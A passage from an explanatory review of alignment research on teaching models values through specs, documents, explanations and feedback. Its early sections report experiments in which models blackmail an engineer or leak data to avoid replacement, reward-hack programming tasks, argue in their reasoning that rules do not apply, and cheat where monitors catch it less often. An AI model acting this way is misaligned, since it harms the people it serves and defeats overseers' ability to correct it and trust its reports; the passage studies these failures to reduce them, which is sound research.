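Seven of the 12 effects are positive and distinguishable from zero, though one only barely, and none is clearly negative. But the values that show an effect vary by model. Llama, the family that Li and colleagues used, shows the largest effect for American culture and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They trained each model only once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so differences in method may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The results still support the weaker claim that documents can change a model's values, but they cast doubt on how reliably documents determine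 what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

### An agent that learns it will be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In tests of agentic misalignment, a model acts as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

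The spec for this experiment gave reasons against such behaviour. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single questions and answers, so they looked very different from a long task with emails and tools. The table shows how often the models then took harmful actions.

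| Training on the spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with chains of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows the first stage of deliberative alignment but leaves out the later reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how well the full method performs. Training on the documents or the demonstrations alone didn't come close to the result of combining them. The combination also beat the middle row when the demonstrations contained no chains of thought. This is useful because training directly on written reasoning may make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

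Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released and got similar figures for the bottom row, 3.3% and 10.7%. They also repeated the fine-tuning, with similar results. They reused the original team's work for the midtraining, so their study confirms the measurements and the fine-tuning but is not a full replication.

Midtraining gave less of an advantage as the number of demonstrations grew. Li and colleagues used between 1,250 and 80,000 demonstrations with the same documents. Midtraining helped at every size, and a midtrained Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many demonstrations to do as well as one without midtraining. But with the largest sets of demonstrations that included chains of thought, Qwen3 approached zero misalignment with or without midtraining. Perhaps midtraining adds little for a developer that can do a lot of later training, or perhaps the test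 had become too easy to show a difference. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to find out.

### Rules with and without explanations

A spec can rely mostly on rules or on the reasons for them. Some argue that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in an unforeseen case. Others reply that values are vague, and that more detailed rules would cover more cases. According to Li and colleagues, this disagreement explains some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

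One experiment compared three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules and what they required. The second added explanations of the values behind each rule, and the third added more detailed subrules instead. The second and third were the same length, and all three had equal amounts of training data, so neither a longer document nor more training data could give the explanations an advantage over the subrules.

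In the expenses office, the first spec might say "Reject claims without receipts." The second would add that receipts show the expense took place. The third would add that a photograph of a blank page or a receipt in another person's name doesn't count, and so on.

Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules reduced misalignment. Explanations were better at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Since subrules also helped, some of the benefit probably comes from making a spec more specific, whether or not it gives reasons.

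Khursheed and colleagues got a different result when they trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on versions of a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. One version gave no reason for the rules. A second said the model should follow them because its constitution assigned them. A third derived the other four rules from the one about America.

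The models learned these reasons well enough to state them. When the researchers asked the models to explain a choice, the second cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But all three models behaved similarly on tests of misalignment and honesty, before and after further training that rewarded them for breaking the rules.

The results may differ because the studies gave their models different kinds of explanation. Khursheed and colleagues' third constitution says the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That might motivate a model to follow the rule, but it wouldn't help it decide whether a particular act is harmful. Similarly, a memo that said "Check receipts because the company wants to win an award for tidy accounts" wouldn't help anyone judge a card statement. An explanation of what harm does to people,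 or what a receipt proves, could help with both motivation and judgement. However, the studies also used different models and tests, and Khursheed and colleagues trained each constitution's model only once, so there are other possible reasons for the difference.

### The experiments on Claude

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this. Many of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

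Researchers first generated situations resembling the tests and collected about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. Training on them reduced misalignment only to 15%, even though each response showed the right choice in a very similar dilemma.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions, which they removed before training. The most effective instructions asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and act openly within society's rules. The resulting responses discussed ethical obligations in more depth, and training on them reduced misalignment to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 responses in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

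Responses produced with and without extra instructions could both include reasons. In one produced without them, an AI that assesses damage to boat propellers refuses to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. In one produced with them, an AI declines to falsify performance records, lists its obligations, objects that the performance measure is unfair and plans to raise this through the proper channels. Both AIs behave well and say why, but the second explains itself more fully and also proposes a better course of action.

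#### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient training set, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude won't name a figure, because the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid. It suggests automating responses that are easy to reverse and requiring human approval for those that could cause serious disruption.

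Three million tokens (words or word fragments) of such advice reduced misalignment to about 1%. A set of examples resembling the tests needed about 85 million tokens to do as well. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The advice set is better evidence of a general change because its conversations are so unlike the tests that the model could not have memorised how to respond to them.

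This result is weaker evidence that the reasons caused the change. In the last step of making the advice set, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misalignment fell only from 22% to 19%. But Claude had also been instructed to follow the constitution when writing the first drafts, and they probably contained reasons too. Rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both.

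Controls like the random highlights would help separate these possibilities. One model could be trained on the rewritten advice with its explanations removed, and another on the same advice with well-written but irrelevant explanations. If the model trained on the original explanations did better than both, that would be much stronger evidence that the content of the explanations mattered.

"Reasons" in these experiments means the explanations Claude gave the user. Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, in which Claude writes out its working before answering, for all these sets of demonstrations. The results therefore show that training on better explanations can change behaviour in new situations, but not that the model's internal reasons match those explanations. A model can leave an important influence out of what it tells the user.

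#### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through synthetic documents, which conveyed its contents better than the same material rewritten as conversations. They suggest this is because a model learns facts from documents during pretraining, whereas chat training mainly teaches it how to use facts it already has.

They combined these documents with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A story can show a character's reasons for a decision, which a record of actions would leave out. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary but difficult conversations, and they did not focus on blackmail. With a large set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

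The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the constitution. The model also gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe, a sign that it hadn't fully adopted what it had learned. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model.

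All these results come from the company that wrote the constitution, trained the models and designed much of the testing. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others. They also don't know how well the methods will work for more capable models or for other developers.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes similar training for Gemini 3 Flash, and is the closest thing to a replication by another large developer. Training on conversations that showed the desired traits improved results on all four safety tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them. The team spent many weeks without useful results from documents. Early versions of the model could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The expenses assistant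 could likewise learn to explain what receipts are for before the memo changed which claims it paid.

The demonstrations also taught the model to ask for clarification too often. The team wanted it to ask when a request was unclear, and each example was reasonable, but together they taught it to ask even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

### Expectations from stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's original misbehaviour. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, some other part of its training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They favour the third. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tool use. When the model was given control of a company's email, it may have treated the situation as the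 start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in such stories.

Some evidence for this comes from versions of a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The researchers think the other names detached the model from the character that safety training had given it. The model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the character offered only partial protection.

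This experiment suggests that some good behaviour depended on the name. It doesn't show that the bad behaviour came from fiction, because a model could behave worse outside its trained character for other reasons. A second experiment supports the researchers' explanation more directly. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment, with no other change to the training. However, such stories might reduce misalignment whatever its cause.

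Other researchers have deliberately changed what a model expects of AIs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that training on documents about misaligned AIs made models behave worse on its tests, while training on documents about aligned AIs made them behave better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on roughly 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, another on a similar amount about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding.

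The copies differed in the expected way on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs usually did about as well as the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs, and both did at least as well as the third. When acting as agents, the copies did not differ significantly overall. Expectations learned in pretraining may therefore have less influence after a lot of reasoning training. But OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its experiment doesn't test Anthropic's combination of documents and good demonstrations.

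Even ordinary chat training may remove the benefit of teaching values through documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used documents to teach compassion for animals, but the improvement disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvement persisted through later training, perhaps because that training reinforced the values in their documents.

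### Examples that contradict the principle

Baines and colleagues built a more demanding version of the cheese experiment. In a fictional shipping network, AI clerks choose which crew to send on each voyage. They can follow a charter based on fairness or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who minimise cost. Both models then learned from 8,192 examples in which the two approaches led to the same choice.

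When the approaches later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents resolved an ambiguity in the examples. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents, those rates fell to 13% and 46%.

Both versions of the charter model still knew the charter and endorsed it about equally in conversation, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed that one had largely stopped following it.

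This sensitivity may be reasonable. The two approaches led to different choices only in the 164 examples, so a learner that relied on its examples had good grounds to revise what it had learned. If the office's staff consistently act against its memo, the assistant may reasonably conclude that the memo is out of date. The danger is that a few mistakes can have the same effect. The assistant might learn more about the office's rules from the habit of approving the director's claims without receipts than from the memo.

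Documents provided more protection in another experiment, in which Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the demonstrations in Qwen2.5's email-agent training with ones that violated the spec. Misalignment rose to 31% with midtraining and 65% without it. When 20% of the demonstrations were bad, the midtrained model reached 67%, about where the original model had started. Li and colleagues had reported a much flatter rise, but their curve began at about 50%, even though their main result for the same training was 5%. The high starting point left less room for misalignment to increase.

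The shipping experiment also tested behaviour that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. The charter had seven clauses that could decide which crew to send. The midtraining documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples, which this time always followed the charter, covered only five. Midtraining raised the largest model's compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without examples of clerks applying them. Explaining a principle therefore helped in cases that the fine-tuning examples did not cover, but not enough to rely on.

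### Rewards that contradict the principle

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (get a high score in a way the developer did not intend). Khursheed and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, tested something close to this. They took models that had learned the rule against gaming evaluations and trained them on programming tasks where cheating could earn a reward. The models still learned to cheat, and adding conversations that rewarded them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

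The training had some effect outside programming. After all the models had gone through the same programming tasks, those that had learned a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks with an obvious way to exploit the grading.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the models that had learned a constitution. By the end, the rates were about the same. A model that had learned a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so that rule was not responsible for the delay.

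The models had retained their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers, their chains of thought included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model produced such arguments before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all. The models produced them about equally often whichever constitution they had learned, including the one that gave no reason for its rules. An assistant rewarded for approving the director's claims might similarly keep the memo's principle but conclude that a dinner invitation proves the dinner took place.

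A developer who reads the chain of thought can at least see such arguments and treat them as a warning. But on one of two programming tests, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by the models with a constitution than by the original model, apparently because the models with a constitution cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

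## How common sense completes an explanation

The finance office's memo allows large sums if the claimant can prove them, but it doesn't say what counts as proof. A colleague would know that a restaurant's menu doesn't prove anyone ate there. Even if the memo spelled this out, its readers would still need to know what a menu is. A model that learns from the memo, or from an officer's comment, has to supply the unstated knowledge itself.

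### What speakers leave out

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, give the example of someone who asks why Bert is wearing shorts and is told that he is in Malta. The answer works because the listener knows that Malta is warm and that people dress lightly in warm places. Speakers estimate what their listener already knows and say only what they think is new. Linguists call the knowledge that speaker and listener both take for granted their common ground.

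A listener can also work backwards from an explanation to a fact they didn't know. Someone who had never heard of Malta might conclude that it is warm, because the answer would otherwise make no sense. Similarly, a new clerk can learn from the comment "No receipt" that the office requires receipts, although the officer only pointed out that one was missing. The clerk can work this out because they know roughly how offices run and assume the comment is relevant.

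People also leave out causes that the listener may not know about. To explain why eating less beef helps the climate, someone might mention methane from cattle but not deforestation. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this selectivity and cite research suggesting that people favour causes that are recent, surprising, intentional or immoral. Selectivity makes omissions hard to interpret. If an officer writes "No receipt" on a claim that also has the wrong project code, the assistant can't tell whether the code is unimportant, too obvious to mention or something the officer missed.

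Even careful wording leaves some gaps. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2022) considers the claim that Puff Daddy's album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The supporting text names the album and then says "it" was released on July 1, 1997. Tan explains that "it" means the album and that the date is when it was released, but doesn't mention that 1997 is a year or give the rules of logic that lead from these facts to the conclusion. Tan regards everyday explanations as necessarily incomplete in this way, though they can still be very useful.

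Step-by-step instructions leave less for the reader to fill in. Tan quotes an instruction to find married couples in news reports by checking whether the words "and his wife" come between two people's names. A programmer could turn this directly into a rule, but the rule would also pair Tom with Anna in "Tom met Peter and his wife Anna", a mistake human readers avoid without being told.

Sometimes the speaker can't fill the gap either. Kunz and Kuhlmann mention the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand things like flush toilets much better than they do. Tan adds that we may know we shouldn't slap a stranger but be unable to explain in detail why. Asking the finance officer for fuller comments will therefore help only up to a point.

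Models' explanations have similar gaps. Kunz and Kuhlmann examined GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions and found explanations in 137 of them. Of these, 79 were selective by one of the paper's counts and 61 by another. They also considered recording how often the explanations relied on common sense, but dropped the question because raters disagreed about it in a trial. Perhaps people find it hard to notice knowledge they supply automatically. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that an explanation that leaves out a biased factor can make a model look unbiased.

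When an officer comments on a claim, the assistant has to infer what the comment leaves unsaid, so two models with different expectations about offices could learn different rules from the same comment.

### The odds against a Friday rule

Updating the odds between rules, as with the 40 past claims, shows how much those expectations can matter. The calculation comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each possible rule after some feedback:

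P(rule | feedback) ∝ P(rule) × P(feedback | rule)

The first term on the right is the rule's prior, its probability before the feedback. The second is how probable the feedback would be if the rule were the intended one. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the staff want the assistant to reject claims filed on a Friday. By coincidence, every rejected claim in the batch also lacks a receipt, and every approved one has a receipt and came in on another day. The decisions fit both rules, so only the priors and the officer's comments can separate them. If the familiar receipt rule has a prior of 0.9 and the Friday rule a prior of 0.0001, the receipt rule starts out 9,000 times as probable.

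The officer then writes comments such as "Another one from Friday". If the comments are independent and each is 4 times as likely when the Friday rule is the intended one, each comment divides the receipt rule's lead by 4. After six comments the lead is 9,000 ÷ 4⁶, or about 2.2. The seventh brings it down to about 0.55, so the Friday rule is now more probable. After nine comments, the Friday rule is at least 19 times as probable as the receipt rule.

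But an officer might also write "Another one from Friday" just to identify a claim. An assistant that expects the rule to be about receipts may read the comment that way. The comment is then almost as likely under the receipt rule as under the Friday rule. If the ratio falls to 1.2, the Friday rule needs 50 comments to overtake the receipt rule. That may be correct if the comment is that ambiguous. But if the assistant chose that reading only because it was already confident about receipts, it has counted its common sense twice, once in the prior and again in every comment.

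If the prior is zero, no number of comments is enough, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

Clearer feedback is the obvious remedy. The comment "We reject claims filed on a Friday, even with a receipt" could be more than 9,000 times as likely under the Friday rule as without it, in which case one comment would be enough. Pasting the same vague remark onto seven claims would help less, because the copies are not independent evidence. The low prior is also reasonable, because without it the assistant might invent a Friday rule whenever an officer mentioned the day.

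### How training differs from the calculation

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) describes training in similar terms, as a search for the parameters that are most probable given the examples and a prior. Real training fits this description only loosely. A network doesn't keep a list of rules with their probabilities, so nobody could look up its prior for the Friday rule. Training changes the parameters in small steps, and the result depends on the step size and the number of passes through the data. Seven passes over one comment could change a model considerably, although an ideal reasoner would count the comment once.

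The order in which a model learns from comments also matters, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever comment comes first. Later training can erase earlier lessons, as it did with the compassion for animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh had taught a model.

The calculation also doesn't show whether the assistant will act on the rule it finds most probable. A trained model might talk about Fridays but still decide by receipts, much as the shipping model that Baines and colleagues trained still endorsed a charter it had largely stopped following. But training can change how a model reads comments as well as which rule it favours. After ten comments about Fridays, the assistant might stop treating the day as a way to identify a claim, and it could then need far fewer than 50 comments.

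A probability of exactly zero is unlikely in a language model, which gives any text at least a tiny probability. The nearest equivalent may be a rule that the model can't represent or apply. For instance, if the form doesn't show the filing date, no comment will let the assistant apply the Friday rule.

### Learning from one explained example

Some learning programs of the 1980s came much closer to having a prior of zero for anything outside their existing knowledge. In explanation-based learning, a program generalised from a single example by proving why the example belonged to a category. It built the proof from a domain theory, a set of rules and facts it already had. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) sets out a general version of the method. One of its examples is learning when it is safe to stack one object on another.

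The program starts with a definition: stacking is safe if the lower object isn't fragile, or if the upper object is lighter than the lower one. Its example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. According to the domain theory, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 by default. The program then takes two steps:

1. It explains the example. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which is less than 5, so the box is lighter than the table and the stacking is safe.
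2. It generalises the explanation. It keeps only the facts that the proof used and replaces the particular numbers with conditions under which the proof still works. The result is that any object can safely go on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

The colours are left out because the proof didn't use them. A program that learned only from labels would need more examples, with objects of other colours, to discover that colour is irrelevant.

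This method could learn the receipt rule from one rejected claim if the theory included the facts that the office pays only for proven expenses and that a receipt is the proof. The program would leave the sum out of the rule, just as it left out the colours. The method could not learn the Friday rule, because nothing in the theory connects the day to the rejection. If a rejected Friday claim had a receipt, the program would find no proof and learn nothing. If it had no receipt, the program would prove that the missing receipt was the reason and learn the wrong rule.

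### Does such a program learn anything new?

Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, argued that programs of this kind gain no knowledge. He described them at what the computer scientist Allen Newell called the knowledge level, where an observer attributes goals and knowledge to a system and ignores how it computes. The argument has three steps:

1. At the knowledge level, a system that knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them logically.
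2. What the program learns follows logically from its domain theory.
3. So the program already knew it, and learning only made it faster to use.

Dietterich's example was LEX2, a program that practised integral calculus problems and learned which operations to try. Even before practising, it could solve every solvable problem given enough time, so practice only made it faster. He wrote that a deductive system without outside input "has no source of novelty".

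The conclusion sounds stronger than it is because the first step counts so much as already known. By the same reasoning, anyone who has learned the rules of chess already knows how to play perfectly. Mitchell and colleagues accept that their method adds no truly new knowledge, but for this reason they call that description somewhat misleading. Dietterich also found it unsatisfying to say that a grandmaster knows no more than a beginner who has learned the rules. He suggested treating the grandmaster's store of familiar positions as a separate system whose knowledge grows.

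Mitchell and colleagues add that, in principle, the method doesn't need an example, since a program could work out the consequences of its theory without one. The example indicates which consequences are worth working out. If a program derived every possible design for a cup, most of its computation would go to cups that nobody makes. In elicitation, a short comment can similarly direct a language model to the consequences worth working out.

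The method also depends heavily on the quality of the theory. If the theory is incomplete, the program may be unable to build a proof. For example, it can't use economics to prove why a particular share doubled in a year, although economics suggests that the company's cash matters more than its president's middle initial. If the theory is inconsistent, the program may build proofs that conflict. For example, the default weight of an end table is 5, but calculating a particular table's weight from its volume and density might give 2. Some theories are complete but too slow to use, as quantum physics would be for reasoning about how to stack boxes.

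A theory can also be wrong. If end tables really weighed 2, the program would conclude that a box weighing 4 could safely be stacked on one, and its proof would contain no logical error. A wrong theory also makes it risky to learn from one example. If the expenses program's theory included the rule that offices reject large sums, a single rejected claim for £640 could lead it to reject every large claim.

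### How far the analogy goes

A language model's pretraining prior serves much the same purpose as a domain theory, and mistakes in it can do similar harm. If the prior includes a false expectation, a few words of feedback can lead the model to a wrong rule that seems well supported.

Dietterich's conclusion doesn't extend to language models, though, because it applies to closed systems that only make deductions. He contrasted LEX2 with MRS, a database program that accepted new facts from its user. MRS had the rule that all men are mortal but couldn't deduce whether Homer was mortal until the user added that Homer was a man. A comment in a prompt can similarly inform a language model, even though the model's parameters stay fixed. Training goes further by changing the parameters, and with them the model's expectations. Enough feedback could therefore teach a model a Friday rule that nothing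 in its pretraining implied.

Language models also generalise from examples beyond what logic supports. Dietterich discussed an earlier program that did this, AQ11, which inferred rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants. He accepted that such programs gain knowledge, but only by making unjustified leaps. Even explanation-based learning could go beyond deduction. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) used it to learn from multiple examples in a system called Soar, and counted the result as new knowledge in Dietterich's sense.

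But new beliefs needn't be true. Dietterich imagined a program that keeps acquiring beliefs without any outside input, by generating random statements and believing any that are consistent with what it already believes. A model that trained on its own explanations could likewise acquire beliefs that nothing outside it supports.

### When explanations help a learner

Hase and Bansal asked when explanations improve a model's answers. They distinguished three uses. An explanation can be a target, which the model learns to produce, like the written reasons that Just and colleagues used. It can be a prior that favours some parameters over others, as highlights do in explanation regularization. Or it can be an input, which the model reads when it answers. They considered inputs the most promising and built a system that looks up explanations of past cases for each new one. In the office, the assistant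 would search the officer's old comments before deciding a claim.

One test of the system used an artificial task in which common sense could not help. Each item is a list of 20 integers with a label of 1 or 0. The first integer is an index, and the explanation for each index contains two pairs of integers. The second integer in the list shows which pair to count. One list, for example, begins with 962 and 1, and its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The 1 means the model must count the first pair, 80 and 40. The list contains more 80s than 40s, so its label is 1. If the second integer had been 2, the model would have had to compare the 17s with the 27s.

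Hase and Bansal trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 5,000 lists with 500 different indexes. It scored about 62% without explanations and over 98% when it could look them up. Training it on ten times as many lists without explanations raised the score only to 87%. The researchers then varied the task and drew up six conditions for success.

| Condition | Evidence from the number task |
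|---|---|
| The explanation helps the model infer something it can't easily get from the case alone | With only a few indexes, the model worked out what to count without explanations |
| An easily computed feature links explanations to new cases | Removing the index from the lists cut accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7% |
| Explanations are relevant to other cases | On new indexes, looking up explanations added 7.6 points if similar indexes had similar explanations, and 4.3 if they didn't |
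| The model knows or can learn how to interpret the explanations | Explanations that gave only the correct pair left accuracy at around 75% |
| The answering model is good enough before the search model starts training | Training both together from the start failed |
| The search model is good enough before the answering model starts training | Adding random noise to the search model at the start could make the search impossible to learn |

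The result for the correct pair is surprising, because a person would find that explanation clearer than one that also gave an irrelevant pair. The model processed the pair as just two more integers at the end of a list. Hase and Bansal warn that we risk anthropomorphising a model whenever we assume it interprets an explanation as we do.

Hase and Bansal also tried training lists in which both pairs always gave the same answer, as the receipt rule and the £500 rule did in the expenses batch. Even with the full explanations, the model didn't learn to rely on the correct pair. They conclude that explanations help a model choose between such pairs only when it already knows how to interpret them. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents that did learn from explanations which of several matching features to use, but these agents had to predict the explanations instead of reading them. Hase and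 Bansal's conclusion may therefore depend on how the learner uses the explanations.

Looking up explanations did not improve performance by a statistically significant amount on three existing datasets with human explanations, whatever the amount of training data. Doubling the ordinary training examples in one of them, from 5,000 to 10,000, improved performance by 1.3 percentage points. Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one of the six conditions wasn't met, but they couldn't tell which. For example, the explanations may have added too little. In one item, a sentence about a baby playing with a guitar neither supports nor contradicts the description "a blonde baby", and the human explanation is that not all babies are blonde, which RoBERTa may well have learned already.

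RoBERTa is far weaker than current models, which follow written explanations much better. Hase and Bansal expected that as models stored more knowledge, they would need fewer explanations to supply it, but that as they got better at interpreting explanations, a good one could help them more on some tasks. For the expenses assistant, a comment about receipts might become unnecessary, while one about Fridays could become more useful if the assistant recognised it as a rule.

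## What feedback can add to what a model knows

Suppose the finance officer writes two comments for the assistant. The first is "Check that the dates on the hotel bill match the trip." This is elicitation, because the assistant can already do it. The second is "We reject claims filed on a Friday." This is teaching, because the assistant couldn't have worked out the rule from general knowledge of offices. The two can look identical in the assistant's behavior, since in both cases it starts to take into account something it had ignored.

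How much feedback people need to give depends on whether a model already has an ability or has to learn it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that someone with few resources might bring out a dangerous ability that a model already has, whereas teaching the model that ability would take more data. A test before training can't tell a hidden ability from a missing one, so they propose measuring how much a model absorbs during training.

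The measure treats each training label as a message. The correct label takes 1 bit to encode if the model gives it a probability of one half, and almost no bits if the model is almost certain of it.

excess description length = sum over the training examples of (cost of the label when the model first meets it − average cost of a new label after training)

Suppose the assistant learns from 40 claims, and a new label takes 0.1 bits to encode after training. If the first three labels take 1 bit each and the rest take 0.1, the excess over 0.1 bits per label adds up to 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 bits. The assistant probably already had the right rule and only needed to find out that it applied. If the first 30 labels take 1 bit each, the excess is 30 × 0.9 = 27 bits, which looks more like teaching the assistant a new rule.

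Random labels give a total of about zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new cases. Learning a format can distort the measure. A model that has to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12" learns the wording quickly, and this early burst of learning could be mistaken for a new ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. They support the measure with proofs and toy examples, but set no number of bits at which elicitation becomes teaching.

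### Is post-training superficial?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. They found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. If the hypothesis is right, most feedback brings out knowledge and capabilities the model already has.

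The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial". Some critics took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score, and showed that they often don't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that allows for this:

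complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score by using the model

According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program require only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program, so the researchers built programs in three ways and measured their lengths. Some contained a prompt, some contained compressed training examples and used them to fine-tune the model, and some contained changes to the model's parameters. Prompts did best at the shortest lengths, examples at medium lengths and parameter changes at the longest. All these lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible length, because someone might find a shorter program.

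The pretrained models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, about as much data as a paragraph of text, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For another model, SmolLM3, the score levelled off only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, making that model's program longer than about a kilobyte had little effect. Pretraining had already made a good score possible, and post-training greatly reduced the program length needed to reach it. However, the post-training data included training examples for the same mathematics test, which may account for part of the change.

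A short program doesn't prove that the model already knew the answer. "We reject claims filed on a Friday, even with a receipt" is about 440 bits uncompressed, a tenth the length of the mathematics program, yet the rule is new to the assistant. The comment only has to add the one missing fact, because the model supplies the language, the calendar and a general idea of how offices work. Much of what people want from a model is also quick to state but absent from the pretraining text. The hypothesis could therefore be true in this form even if the model often learns something new from feedback.

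Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used a narrower definition. They counted as superficial whatever a model could gain through changes to its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of next word. They adjusted only this layer in pretrained Llama 2 models to imitate the chat versions.

On tests of harmful requests and toxic language, the adjusted models did as well as the chat versions, with no harmful answers. On average, they recovered 58% of the chat versions' improvement in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. In one problem about the total cost of some pastries, the adjusted model set out the steps as the chat version did and got the three subtotals right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894 instead of 694.

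Despite the safety result, the chat models may have learned how a refusal begins without learning what makes a request harmful, and counting harmful answers wouldn't reveal this. The chat versions differed most from the pretrained models in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and the final layer captured almost all of that difference.

The 58% figure may also reflect the method more than mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the final layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to that layer. Results in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the layers that change most are not necessarily the ones where change is most useful. Fine-tuning changed the last layers most, but updating only the middle layers gave a better result in mathematics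 (37.5%) than updating all layers (28%).

### Ten rounds with a tutor who knows the answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model with a well-informed tutor would eventually get everything right, as it should if feedback could add whatever the model lacked. A solver model answered a question. If it was wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake and the solver tried again, up to ten times. The tutor had the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, where one existed, a full solution. It was told not to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared anyway.

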